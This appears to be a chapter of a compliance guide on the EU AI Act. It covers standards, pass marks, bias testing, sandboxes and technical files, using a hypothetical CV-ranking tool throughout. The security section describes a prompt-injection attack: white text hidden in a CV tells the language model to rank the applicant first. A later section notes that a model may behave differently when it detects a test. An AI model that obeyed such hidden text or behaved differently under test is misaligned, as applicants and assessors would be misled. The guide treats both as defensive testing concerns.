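The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 contains a table comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001. Many of the chapters match, including those on planning, support and management responsibility. The table lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for complying with regulation or for the chapter on system changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

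A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore reuse many of its procedures. But even a perfect management audit would not show whether the tool ranks older applicants fairly. An employer who receives the certificate from a salesperson should also ask for test results.

Common specifications would solve much of the legal problem. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write them if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline. A provider that didn't follow them would have to show that its own solution was at least as good.

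The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications. It prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. It said it might fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The Commission's choice not to write its own technical rules was reasonable while the draft standards seemed close to completion. It would have needed many of the experts working on the standards, and companies might have had to switch from its rules to the standards within a year. The choice becomes harder to defend if more drafts slip into the second half of 2027. The Commission says that any alternative must be available by the time the legal requirements apply, and it can't write and adopt technical rules for six or seven articles in a few weeks.

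**Commission guidelines** are quicker to produce. They aren't binding, but a national inspector will probably read them before visiting the CV firm, so ignoring them is risky. They are most useful for settling what a word in the law means. They are less likely to give a test method, so a provider usually needs something else as well.

Research institutes, governments and audit firms have also written **assessment catalogues**, which are structured lists of questions, tests and evidence. Singapore's AI Verify is similar. A small firm can use a catalogue to find checks it had forgotten, such as whether recruiters know how to override a ranking. But the catalogue may have been written for other laws or products, so the firm has to match each question to an article of the AI Act and examine any questions or articles left without a match.

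### Choosing yardsticks for the CV tool

The CV firm can't apply one document to every requirement, so it could work through them one at a time, roughly as follows.

1. **Split the article into separate claims.** Article 10 covers where the data came from, how people labelled it, whether it represents the applicants and whether it contains bias. One yardstick may suit the labelling and say nothing useful about bias.
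2. **Look for a cited standard and read its annex.** For the firm's management procedures, this leads to EN 18286.
3. **Otherwise, start from the European draft.** The firm should note the edition and date, since a later one may differ.
4. **Fill the gaps from other texts.** For human oversight, the firm might combine the wording of Article 14 with Commission guidelines and an assessment catalogue. For bias, it should also look at employment discrimination law, which applies to its customers whatever happens to the AI standards.
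5. **Check the yardstick itself.** A rule that "recruiters should understand the scores" leaves too much to the tester's mood. A better one would name what a recruiter must be able to explain about a score after reading the instructions.
6. **Write down the choice, the reason for it and the date for the next review.** Article 17 requires the provider to document which technical specifications it applies and, where harmonised standards don't cover everything, how else it will comply.

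For the check in step 5, the firm can borrow from the Commission's checklist for standards. The Commission looks at whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could repeat its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product's design and properties rather than its maker's competence. (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses what the standards should be like.) A yardstick that the firm invented should meet the same criteria, or an inspector will have trouble telling whether the tool passed.

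If the firm tests the tool before choosing a text to measure it against, it may be tempted to pick one that the tool already satisfies. Choosing the text and recording the date before the main tests takes little effort, guards against this, and makes the result more convincing to a customer.

If a finished standard later turns out to be stricter than the firm's own criteria, the firm has not automatically broken the law, because harmonised standards are voluntary. But it would have to explain why its weaker criteria still satisfy the legal requirement, and an inspector would have a detailed text to compare them with. Criteria that are slightly too strict are therefore safer than criteria that seem only just defensible.

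### The dispute over who writes the standards

The people who write a standard on bias in hiring tools could influence who gets a job, but they are unelected and most are not publicly known. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat writing standards as a private matter.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to harmonised standards that the standards bodies sell. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law. Since the Commission has now cited EN 18286, the CV firm should be able to rely on this judgment to ask the Commission for access to the text.

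Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, argued that the same principles should apply while experts are still writing the standards. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the AI committee. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a better balance between companies and other interests.

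The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). In its written reply, dated 12 February 2026, the Commission made three main arguments.

The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and pointed out that seven of its officials followed the committee's work as observers. They attend meetings and comment on drafts but do not write them. The Commission also decides whether to cite each finished standard, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to those it cites.

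It also argued that a draft has no legal effect, so the Court's ruling on free access does not apply until the standard is cited. In its view, disclosing drafts and working papers before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission said that companies need to take part in the committee because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It had no official figures on the committee's makeup, but referred to a survey launched within the committee in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

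The survey doesn't settle the matter. The committee's internal platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Even the Commission could not see their other affiliations there, so nobody outside can check the survey's categories. "Independents" could also include consultants with clients in the industry, and the complaint was partly about undisclosed clients. A head count would also miss differences in influence. An expert whose employer pays her to work on standards full-time can write more of a draft than an academic who joins one call a month.

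There is better evidence that groups outside industry can have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286, the quality management standard, from the beginning and expects it to strengthen consumer protection. But quality management was easier to agree on than bias or human oversight, where companies and the people affected by their systems are more likely to want different things.

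The Commission's legal argument about drafts is fairly strong, because both judgments concerned standards that already had legal effects. Its commercial argument is weaker when applied to the experts' identities. Publishing a draft might reduce sales of the finished standard, but it is hard to see how naming an expert's employer would. The committee's code of conduct nevertheless tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. This may help some experts speak more freely, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to know whether a weak requirement reflects technical limits or somebody's business interests.

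In a follow-up letter in May 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies become more open.

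The Commission did not break its duties, so the finding gives a provider no reason to distrust EN 18286. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act on the request, and the Commission doesn't run the standards bodies. The Commission could still use its position as their customer, for instance by making the publication of affiliations a condition of its next standardisation request or of its grants to them.

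### The proposed reform of standard-setting

The Commission's October 2026 proposal includes a four-year target for developing a standard. The AI programme is a useful test of how much the proposal would help.

EN 18286 took 38 months from the first request to adoption, less than the four years the Commission now proposes as a target. The logging standard will have taken four years if it appears on time in May 2027. Had the AI standards taken exactly as long as the target allows, they would all have arrived that month, nine months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Faster committees would help, but legislators would also have to request standards earlier or set dates that depend on the standards being ready.

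Faster standard-setting can also make participation harder. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the existing system found that organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still struggled with long processes, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation. Shorter projects could reduce that cost. But if a project is shorter because a small group drafts the text and a vote is dropped, as the October 2025 decision allowed, an organisation with one part-time expert may not see the draft until it is nearly finished.

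EU funding partly corrects the imbalance. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this money covers work on all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery. An organisation that has to follow six or more AI drafts at once needs people who understand both machine learning and discrimination law, and large technology companies also want to hire them.

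A faster committee would also be no more entitled to decide questions of value, such as how much a hiring tool's error rates may differ between men and women. If neither the standard nor the Commission sets a limit, the CV firm will have to set one itself and explain why it is low enough.

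## Testing an AI product and setting the pass mark

Before the CV firm can test for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, it has to turn that phrase into a claim that a test could prove wrong, which takes six decisions. The answers in this table are examples, and another firm could defend different ones.

| Decision | Question | Possible answer for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What will people do with the output? | A recruiter reads the top 40 of 400 CVs |
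| Population | For whom must it work? | Applicants for office jobs, including older people and people with foreign degrees |
| Metric | Which errors count? | Strong applicants whom the tool leaves out of the top 40 |
| Threshold | How many errors are too many? | 5% of strong applicants |
| Sample size | How many cases must the firm test? | 59 strong applicants |
| Decision rule | Which result is a pass? | The tool misses none of the 59 |

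The firm should settle all six before it sees any results.

### The choices behind "accurate enough"

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are correct. *Is Your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system performs its intended task. A provider must list its metrics in the technical file, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people. The paper identifies four choices that shape the result: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

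One app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photos of moles came with a claim of 99.8% accuracy. If two in every 1,000 people had melanoma, software that told everyone they did not have it would also be right 99.8% of the time, while missing every case.

Two other metrics would expose it. Recall is the share of melanomas that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be melanoma. Sending more patients to a dermatologist usually raises recall and lowers precision, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary appointments to accept for each cancer found early. A developer can weight the two metrics and merge them into one score, but separate figures are easier to check. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, an outsider will struggle to work out what value judgement the merged score contains.

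If the CV tool puts a weak applicant in the top 40, the recruiter wastes a few minutes, but if it leaves out a strong one, that person loses the chance of a job. The employer pays for the tool, so the firm has a commercial reason to worry more about the recruiter's wasted time.

The choice of test data can hide errors too. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of groups, such as men and women, as the full data. Matching these proportions gets harder with each extra characteristic. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two outcomes make 80 combinations, so a test set of 400 people would have an average of five in each. The tool could perform badly for black women even if its results for women and for black applicants both looked acceptable.

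The obvious way to set the pass mark is to compare the product with a person doing the same job, but the right level depends on the use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check-up should do better than the dermatologist, whereas a lower level may be enough if it only supports a family doctor. People may also fall short of a proposed pass mark themselves. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, runs a test programme called the AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a discussion about software that writes up medical consultations. Some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes.

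The human answers used to judge a product are sometimes wrong. Octopath, a product in the same programme, looks for dividing cells on tissue slides. It reportedly found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of its detections were real. A tester who treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have marked some correct detections as false alarms.

The CV firm has a similar problem because it adjusted its tool using recruiters' ratings. If it tests the tool against ratings from the same recruiters, it will measure how closely the tool agrees with them, including with any prejudices they have. Ratings from a separate panel that sees the CVs without names would be a better comparison, though still imperfect.

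Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to describe a procedure and leave the value judgements to providers. They analysed the law and the technical literature but did not test a product, so they can't say how often these judgements change whether a product passes. But the melanoma example shows that a pass mark means little unless the reader knows the metric and the test data.

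### How many tests a claim needs

A stricter limit takes more tests. Suppose the firm wants to show that its tool misreads fewer than 1% of CVs, for instance by overlooking a degree. The success-run theorem from the stent inspections applies here too, and it follows from simple probability. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the tool would have a chance of 0.99ⁿ of reading *n* independent CVs correctly in a row. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

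0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The firm therefore needs 299 CVs without a single misreading. If it wants to allow one misreading, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. The firm must choose between the two plans before testing. If it plans for 299 CVs but adds 174 more if it finds one misreading, a tool with a 1% error rate will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

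A plan that allows no failures can also fail good products. A tool that misreads one CV in 1,000 has an error rate one-tenth of the limit, yet it would fail the test of 299 about one time in four, compared with about one time in twelve for the longer test.

The firm may also want to make the same claim for each of five age groups. If it divides 299 CVs among them, each group gets about 60, and 60 correct readings show only that the group's error rate is below about 4.9%. Showing a rate below 1% in every group takes 299 CVs per group, or 1,495 in total. Even the tool that misreads one CV in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of reading all 1,495 correctly. With 473 CVs per group and one misreading allowed in each, its chance of passing rises to 65%, but the firm has to test 2,365 CVs.

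Five tests also give a bad tool five chances to pass by luck. If the tool misread 1% of CVs in every group, it would have more than a one in five chance of passing in at least one group. This does no harm if the firm sells the tool only when it passes in all five. But if the firm wants to tell customers which groups the tool works for, it should require 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 CVs per group without a misreading, or 2,295 in total.

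All these numbers depend on the tests being independent. The firm learns much less from testing twenty copies of one CV in different fonts than from testing twenty different people's CVs.

### Differences between groups

To check for bias, the firm runs the tool on old applications for several vacancies, from 200 men and 200 women. It counts applicants as selected if the tool ranks them high enough for a recruiter to read their CVs. The tool selects 50 men (25%) and 36 women (18%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.72.

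A well-known pass mark for this ratio is 0.8. US agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. The AI Act contains no such number. The firm's tool falls short of 0.8, but 400 applicants are too few to pin the ratio down. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/36 − 1/200 + 1/50 − 1/200) ≈ 0.194

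The 95% interval is then 0.72 × e^(±1.96 × 0.194), or about 0.49 to 1.05. This is approximate, partly because applicants for one job compete for the same places. The results are consistent with a tool that selects women at about half the rate of men, or with one that slightly favours women. Whether the tool passes depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Verdict on the CV tool |
|---|---|
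| Pass if the measured ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail |
| Pass only if the whole interval is above 0.8 | Fail |
| Fail only if the whole interval is below 0.8 | Pass |

Under the most lenient rule, a firm can pass by testing hardly anyone, because a tiny sample gives a very wide interval. Requiring the whole interval to be above 0.8 puts the burden of proof on the firm and gives it a reason to run larger tests. That fits the AI Act better, since the provider has to demonstrate compliance.

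Comparing only the measured ratio with 0.8 is simple, but it fails many fair tools. If a tool's true selection rate were 25% for both men and women, a test with 200 of each would still put one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's about one time in five. At the selection rates it measured, the firm would need about 270 people in each group to show that the difference isn't due to chance, and about 2,600 in each to show that the ratio is below 0.8.

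Even an exact ratio wouldn't explain the difference. The men in the sample may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may mark people down for career breaks, which more women take. The firm could check by comparing only applicants a panel rated equally qualified. A ratio above 0.8 wouldn't make the tool lawful, because EU discrimination law sets no such threshold.

Another test checks whether gendered words affect an applicant's score. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes swapping such words, including pronouns and stereotyped job titles, in interview transcripts from which software extracts skills. The CV firm could do the same with CVs. If a score changes when only the gendered words do, the applicant's experience can't be the reason. The paper also proposes separating problems that must stop the process until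 someone corrects them from those that the provider may log and watch. The framework is a proposal without test results. Swapping words would not reveal a penalty for career breaks, so the firm would also need to compare selection rates.

To test for ethnic bias, the firm has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The firm must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. It must also restrict access to the data, and delete the data after correcting the bias. No other party may have access, which protects applicants but could make it harder to bring in an outside tester.

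### Robustness and security

The AI Act also requires robustness but doesn't specify what a system has to withstand. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a provider can't test robustness until it has decided which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances.

Two studies of software that detects disease in medical images used the same general type of neural network but tested it in very different ways. For kidney cancer, researchers tampered with images using six methods of attack, each at three strengths. For tuberculosis, they trained the software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured how well the software separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change in images. Software that passed either test could still fail the other.

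For the CV tool, the ranking should hardly change when an applicant uses two columns, makes a typing error or sends a different type of file. The firm could rerun a set of applications with only the layout changed and require that no more than 2% of the applicants drop out of the top 40, though someone would still have to justify the 2% limit.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can settle such details. They propose adding standards for particular fields, along with a regularly updated collection of test methods that providers could contribute to. A standard for recruitment tools would help the CV firm more than another general one, but the standards bodies are already behind with the general standards, so the collection of test methods could probably start sooner.

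Security needs a different kind of pass mark. A random sample can estimate how often accidental errors occur, but an attacker looks for one trick that works and then repeats it. An applicant might hide white text in her CV that tells the language model to rank her first. Testing 299 ordinary CVs without finding a misreading would not show whether this trick works. The firm could give skilled testers a list of known attacks and a week to invent new ones, and pass the tool only if none of the attacks moves a weak applicant into the top 40. The result would hold only against attackers with similar skill and time.

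Some providers can rely on work they have done under another law. Under the July 2026 amendments, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### A self-certification of emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software behind an art installation called RIOT, tested it, improved it and tested it again. In the installation, a webcam films the visitor, software classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film on the screen changes to match. The researchers followed an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and examined two of its six areas, reliability and fairness.

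The rebuilt original model was right 53.88% of the time. Tests also showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four emotions, a weakness its documentation had not shown. The researchers could not check fairness at first because the images came without information on age, sex or race. They added more images, used other software to estimate these characteristics and built a larger model.

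| Result for the improved model | Figure |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (pass mark: 60%) | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and for men | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria in both areas. They left the weak result for older people as a known limitation because they could not find more images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that this weakness would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses.

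The system passed because the 60% mark applied to the average. It would have failed if the mark had applied to each age group. The study gives no reason for choosing 60%, or for accepting a gap of almost eight points between racial groups. The new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, so it may now be overconfident. The study also changed the images as well as the model, so the 14-point rise in accuracy is not a like-for-like comparison. The study is better evidence for testing the product itself, since the documents alone had revealed neither the low confidence nor the gaps between groups.

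The researchers stress that the exercise was not a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and filling it in does not replace the Act's procedure or lead to an EU declaration of conformity. The researchers covered only two of the catalogue's six areas and did not assess a quality management system. Until harmonised standards exist, the provider of an emotion recognition system would also have to involve a notified body, because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics.

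### Leaked answers and untypical tests

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the test cases or near copies of them. This is called test-data leakage, and the CV firm could cause it by accident. Someone who applied for three jobs has probably sent three nearly identical CVs, and a random split may put two of them in the training data and one in the test data. The firm can prevent this by keeping all of an applicant's CVs in the same set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest something similar for patients with several skin photos.

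The firm has less control over the language model its tool is built on, which the developer may have trained on CVs from the web. Applications written after that model was finished are safer to test with, because it can't have been trained on them. A test set can also become less reliable if engineers adjust the tool after each failure and retest it on the same CVs, so the firm should keep one set unused until the final test.

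Some products behave differently during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model might also behave differently, without anyone having planned it, if it detects signs of a test such as invented names or unusually tidy documents. The firm can make its test CVs look ordinary, mix them with real ones during a trial and check whether the tool treats the two differently.

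A provider that tests its own product also chooses the test cases. Even in China, where the state sets the pass marks, companies may write their own questions. The MHRA says that a benchmark dataset for regulatory assessment needs to be independent of the manufacturer's development process. But such a dataset can become outdated, and it loses its value if developers train on it. There is no independent benchmark that the CV firm could adopt. It could ask a few customers for old applications its engineers have never seen, if data-protection law allows, and have someone outside the team run the test.

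### Sandboxes and trials in real use

Tests on old applications can't show how recruiters will behave once they trust the tool. A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) credits the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser. Britain's financial regulator was the first to use it, in 2016, for financial technology. Under the AI Act, every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved this deadline from August 2026.

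Providers may also run trials in real conditions outside a sandbox. This option originally covered the uses listed in Annex III, and the Omnibus extended it to products such as medical devices. For vehicles and other Section B products, each country can decide whether to allow such trials under the Act. The Act generally requires participants' informed consent and limits a trial to six months, which can be extended by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The CV firm could meet that condition by running its tool without showing the results to the recruiter, who would read every CV herself. It could then check which of the people she invited the tool would have left out.

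Spain was the only EU country with a working AI sandbox in August 2025, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The sandbox had opened that April with 12 high-risk systems. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports that the programme received 44 applications and that 11 systems had completed it when it closed on 12 June 2026. Participants first learned their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked them against the AI Act.

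The main result was guidance for other companies. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published two introductory guides, 13 technical guides and a checklist tool. The ministry's announcement gives no error rates and doesn't explain why one of the 12 systems dropped out. The published results therefore show that companies can work through the requirements with help, but they don't show how well the products performed.

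The second phase of Britain's AI Airlock, from April 2025 to March 2026, produced more evidence about products. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. Three were tested in more than one environment, and the other four only in simulations. The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* explains that virtual tests use de-identified records or simulated data, while real-world tests take place in clinical settings without affecting patients' care.

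The most useful results concern TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. The company tested two safeguards, first offline and then silently alongside real use. One removes invented content and worked in both settings. The other blocks attempts to manipulate the language model into going beyond its purpose. It made a large difference offline but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the software.

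The software sometimes went beyond its purpose anyway. The tests detected possible out-of-scope content, such as text that came close to a diagnosis, in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. A company that tested only against attackers could have missed much of this content, though it would still need to test against attacks because one may come later.

In real use, TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, or roughly one error in 90. Participants in the programme worried that users would stop checking such reliable output carefully and miss the remaining errors. If the CV firm counts on recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes, it should test whether they still do after several months.

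The MHRA also warns against confusing a statistically detectable difference with one that matters to patients. The same applies to hiring. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the CV firm could detect a difference between selection rates of 25% and 24.5%, which may matter little. With 200 in each, it could not rule out chance as the cause of a difference between 25% and 18%. A larger sample makes the measurement more precise, but the firm still has to decide what difference is acceptable.

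MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, although the regulator helped frame the questions and advised on methods. The TORTUS results are more convincing than a typical maker's claim because they show that one safeguard didn't work as hoped, but nobody independent has repeated the tests.

Completing a sandbox does not give a product a presumption of conformity. Anyone can read a harmonised standard and apply it in the same way, whereas a sandbox produces one authority's view of one version of a product. Ahern warns that the authorities running national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently and that companies could shop around for the most favourable sandbox. A presumption would make this worse, because a company could use a lenient sandbox's approval throughout the EU.

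Participants can ask the authority for written proof of what they have successfully done, and the authority also gives them an exit report. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents positively into account. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act while it takes part, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

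Ahern still doubts that sandboxes will attract enough companies, because participation is voluntary, the rules stay fully in force and companies may worry about confidentiality. Timing is another problem, since Spain's programme took 14 months. If the CV firm entered a new sandbox in August 2027 and took as long, it would finish in October 2028, nine months after it planned to start selling.

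## Writing the technical file and running the quality system

Besides the CV firm's test results, an assessor needs to know what the tool is for, how the firm built it, which risks the firm considered and whether the version it tested is the one it sells. Under the AI Act, this information goes into a technical file, which describes one product, and quality management documents, which describe how the company works on all its products.

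According to the European Commission's text of Annex VII, a provider that uses a notified body sends it both sets, plus a list of every AI system that the same quality system covers. The CV firm does not send them to anyone, but someone on its staff must check them before the sale, and an authority may ask for them later. The firm must keep them for ten years after the tool goes on sale, until January 2038. A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a start-up that keeps its file in a wiki with backups and leaves the access details with a notary for ten years. Each member state must decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

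### The contents of the file

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the file before the product goes on sale and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points, which the table groups by subject.

| Part of the file | What Annex IV requires | Example from the CV firm |
|---|---|---|
| Description (point 1) | Purpose, provider and version; the hardware and other software it works with; how customers receive it; user interface and instructions | Version 2.3, a web service that ranks applicants for office jobs |
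| Design and data (most of point 2) | Development steps, including bought-in tools; logic, assumptions and trade-offs; architecture and computing resources; the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning; planned changes; cybersecurity | Where the recruiters' ratings came from |
| Risk management (point 5, part of point 3) | The risk management system; foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | An analysis of career breaks |
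| Test evidence (point 4, parts of points 2 and 3) | Methods, data and metrics, and why the metrics suit the product; accuracy overall and for specific groups; dated and signed reports | A report on strong applicants whom the tool leaves out |
| Human oversight (parts of points 2 and 3) | Measures that help people supervise the system and interpret its output; what input it needs | A screen that explains each score |
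| Monitoring plan (point 9) | How the provider will evaluate performance after sale | A quarterly comparison of selection rates |
| Changes and legal documents (points 6 to 8) | Changes over the product's life; standards applied, or the solutions used instead; a copy of the EU declaration of conformity | EN 18286, plus the firm's own solutions |

One of the design items is what the system is "designed to optimise for". The CV firm should state that its tool predicts how highly past recruiters would have rated an applicant, which may differ from how well the applicant would do the job. An assessor who reads this knows to look for a test against a judgement other than those recruiters' ratings.

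The technical file is longer when standards are missing, because a provider can list a cited harmonised standard it has applied but otherwise has to describe its own solution in detail. In December 2026 the CV firm could list only EN 18286 and would have to describe its own solutions for the rest.

The firm may also have to draft its monitoring plan without a template. The Commission's deadline for publishing guidance with a voluntary template is 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

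### One hazard, from identification to acceptance

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a cycle that the provider repeats throughout the product's life. One hazard is that the CV tool may mark people down for a career break, for example to look after a child.

The firm starts by identifying how the tool could hurt someone. It adjusted the tool using recruiters' old ratings, and some of those recruiters may have disliked gaps in a CV. A strong applicant with a two-year gap could fall from 30th place to 60th, and then nobody would read her CV.

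Next, the firm estimates how often this happens and how serious it is. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants for a typical job have had a long break. The firm closes the gap in each of these CVs, one at a time, and finds that six people who missed the top 40 would have reached it. If its customers fill 500 such jobs a year, about 3,000 applicants miss the top 40 because of a break. The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone below 40th place.

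Article 9 sets an order for reducing the risk. The firm must first change the design, as far as that is technically feasible. For example, it could delete employment dates before the model reads a CV and pass on only the total years of experience. It then adds controls for the risk that remains, such as showing the recruiter ten random CVs from below the top 40. Finally, it gives users information and training. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if the firm could have fixed the design. If the firm deletes the dates, the tool can no longer account for how recent someone's experience is, and the firm should record that trade-off in the file.

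Before it tests the new design, the firm must choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". It might require 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of applicants with breaks lose a place because of the break. It would then have to test 149 such applicants and find no cases, according to the formula from the stent inspections. The test is worth running even though the dates have been removed, because the language model could infer a break from a phrase like "returning to work".

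If the tool passes, the firm still has to judge the remaining risk. With a true rate just under 2%, almost 400 applicants a year would lose a place. Article 9 requires the provider to find the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall, but gives no criterion for deciding what is acceptable. The overall judgement matters because a 58-year-old with a foreign degree and a career break could face three hazards at once.

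The provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or information. Within that limit, it must consider children and other vulnerable groups. If employers use the tool to fill apprenticeships, for instance, it will rank 16-year-olds with almost no work history. If monitoring data reveals new hazards after sale, the provider repeats the risk management steps.

### What the quality system has to contain

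The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 aspects of a quality management system, all of which the provider must put in writing:

- **Planning and people:** a strategy for complying with the law, including how the company handles product changes; resources, including security of supply; and a framework showing who is responsible for what.
- **Building and checking:** procedures for design, for development and quality control, for testing, and for handling data; the technical specifications the company applies; and the Article 9 risk management system.
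- **After sale:** monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.
- **Communication and records:** contact with authorities, customers and others, and record-keeping.

For the CV firm, security of supply includes what it would do if the developer withdrew the language model. Many of the other aspects should leave records in the technical file. If the firm's procedure requires a second engineer to review every retraining, an assessor can ask for the signed review of version 2.3. If there isn't one, the firm has either lost the record or ignored its own procedure.

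The article doesn't specify how often the firm should test or who should approve a release. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that draft EN 18286 translates the article into controls that a firm can implement and audit. Banks and other financial institutions can largely rely on the governance rules they already follow, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incidents.

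### Linking requirements to evidence

A traceability table lets an assessor find the evidence for a legal requirement. The AI Act doesn't require one, but AESIA describes something similar, a master document that links each item to the relevant part of the Act and gives the item's location. One row of the CV firm's table might look like this.

| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Person responsible | Version |
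|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5), acceptable remaining risk | Fewer than 2% of applicants with career breaks lose a top-40 place because of the break | Test report 14: no cases among 149 applicants, signed 4 October 2027 | Head of testing | 2.3 |

A row with every cell filled can hide a more serious gap than an empty cell, which is easy to notice. For example, the firm might switch to a newer language model in November, call the result version 2.4 and update the last cell. When the assessor opens report 14, she will see that it covers version 2.3 and that the firm has no evidence for the product it is about to sell. She might also find that the report compares men with women but never mentions career breaks, or that the head of testing left in the summer and nobody took over.

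A notified body could then demand a new test. At the CV firm, the employee who checks the file has to catch the problem herself, so she should open the reports instead of just confirming that every cell is filled in.

### Documenting a bought-in model

The CV firm knows how it built its own software but not how another company built the language model that the software uses. Annex IV requires the firm to describe any pre-trained system it uses and how it integrated or modified that system. The firm can record the model's exact version, its settings, the data used to adjust it and the results of the firm's own tests. It can also attach the developer's model card, a short document on the model's intended uses, tests and limits. But the firm can't find out from the outside which CVs the developer trained the model on, and it should say so in the file.

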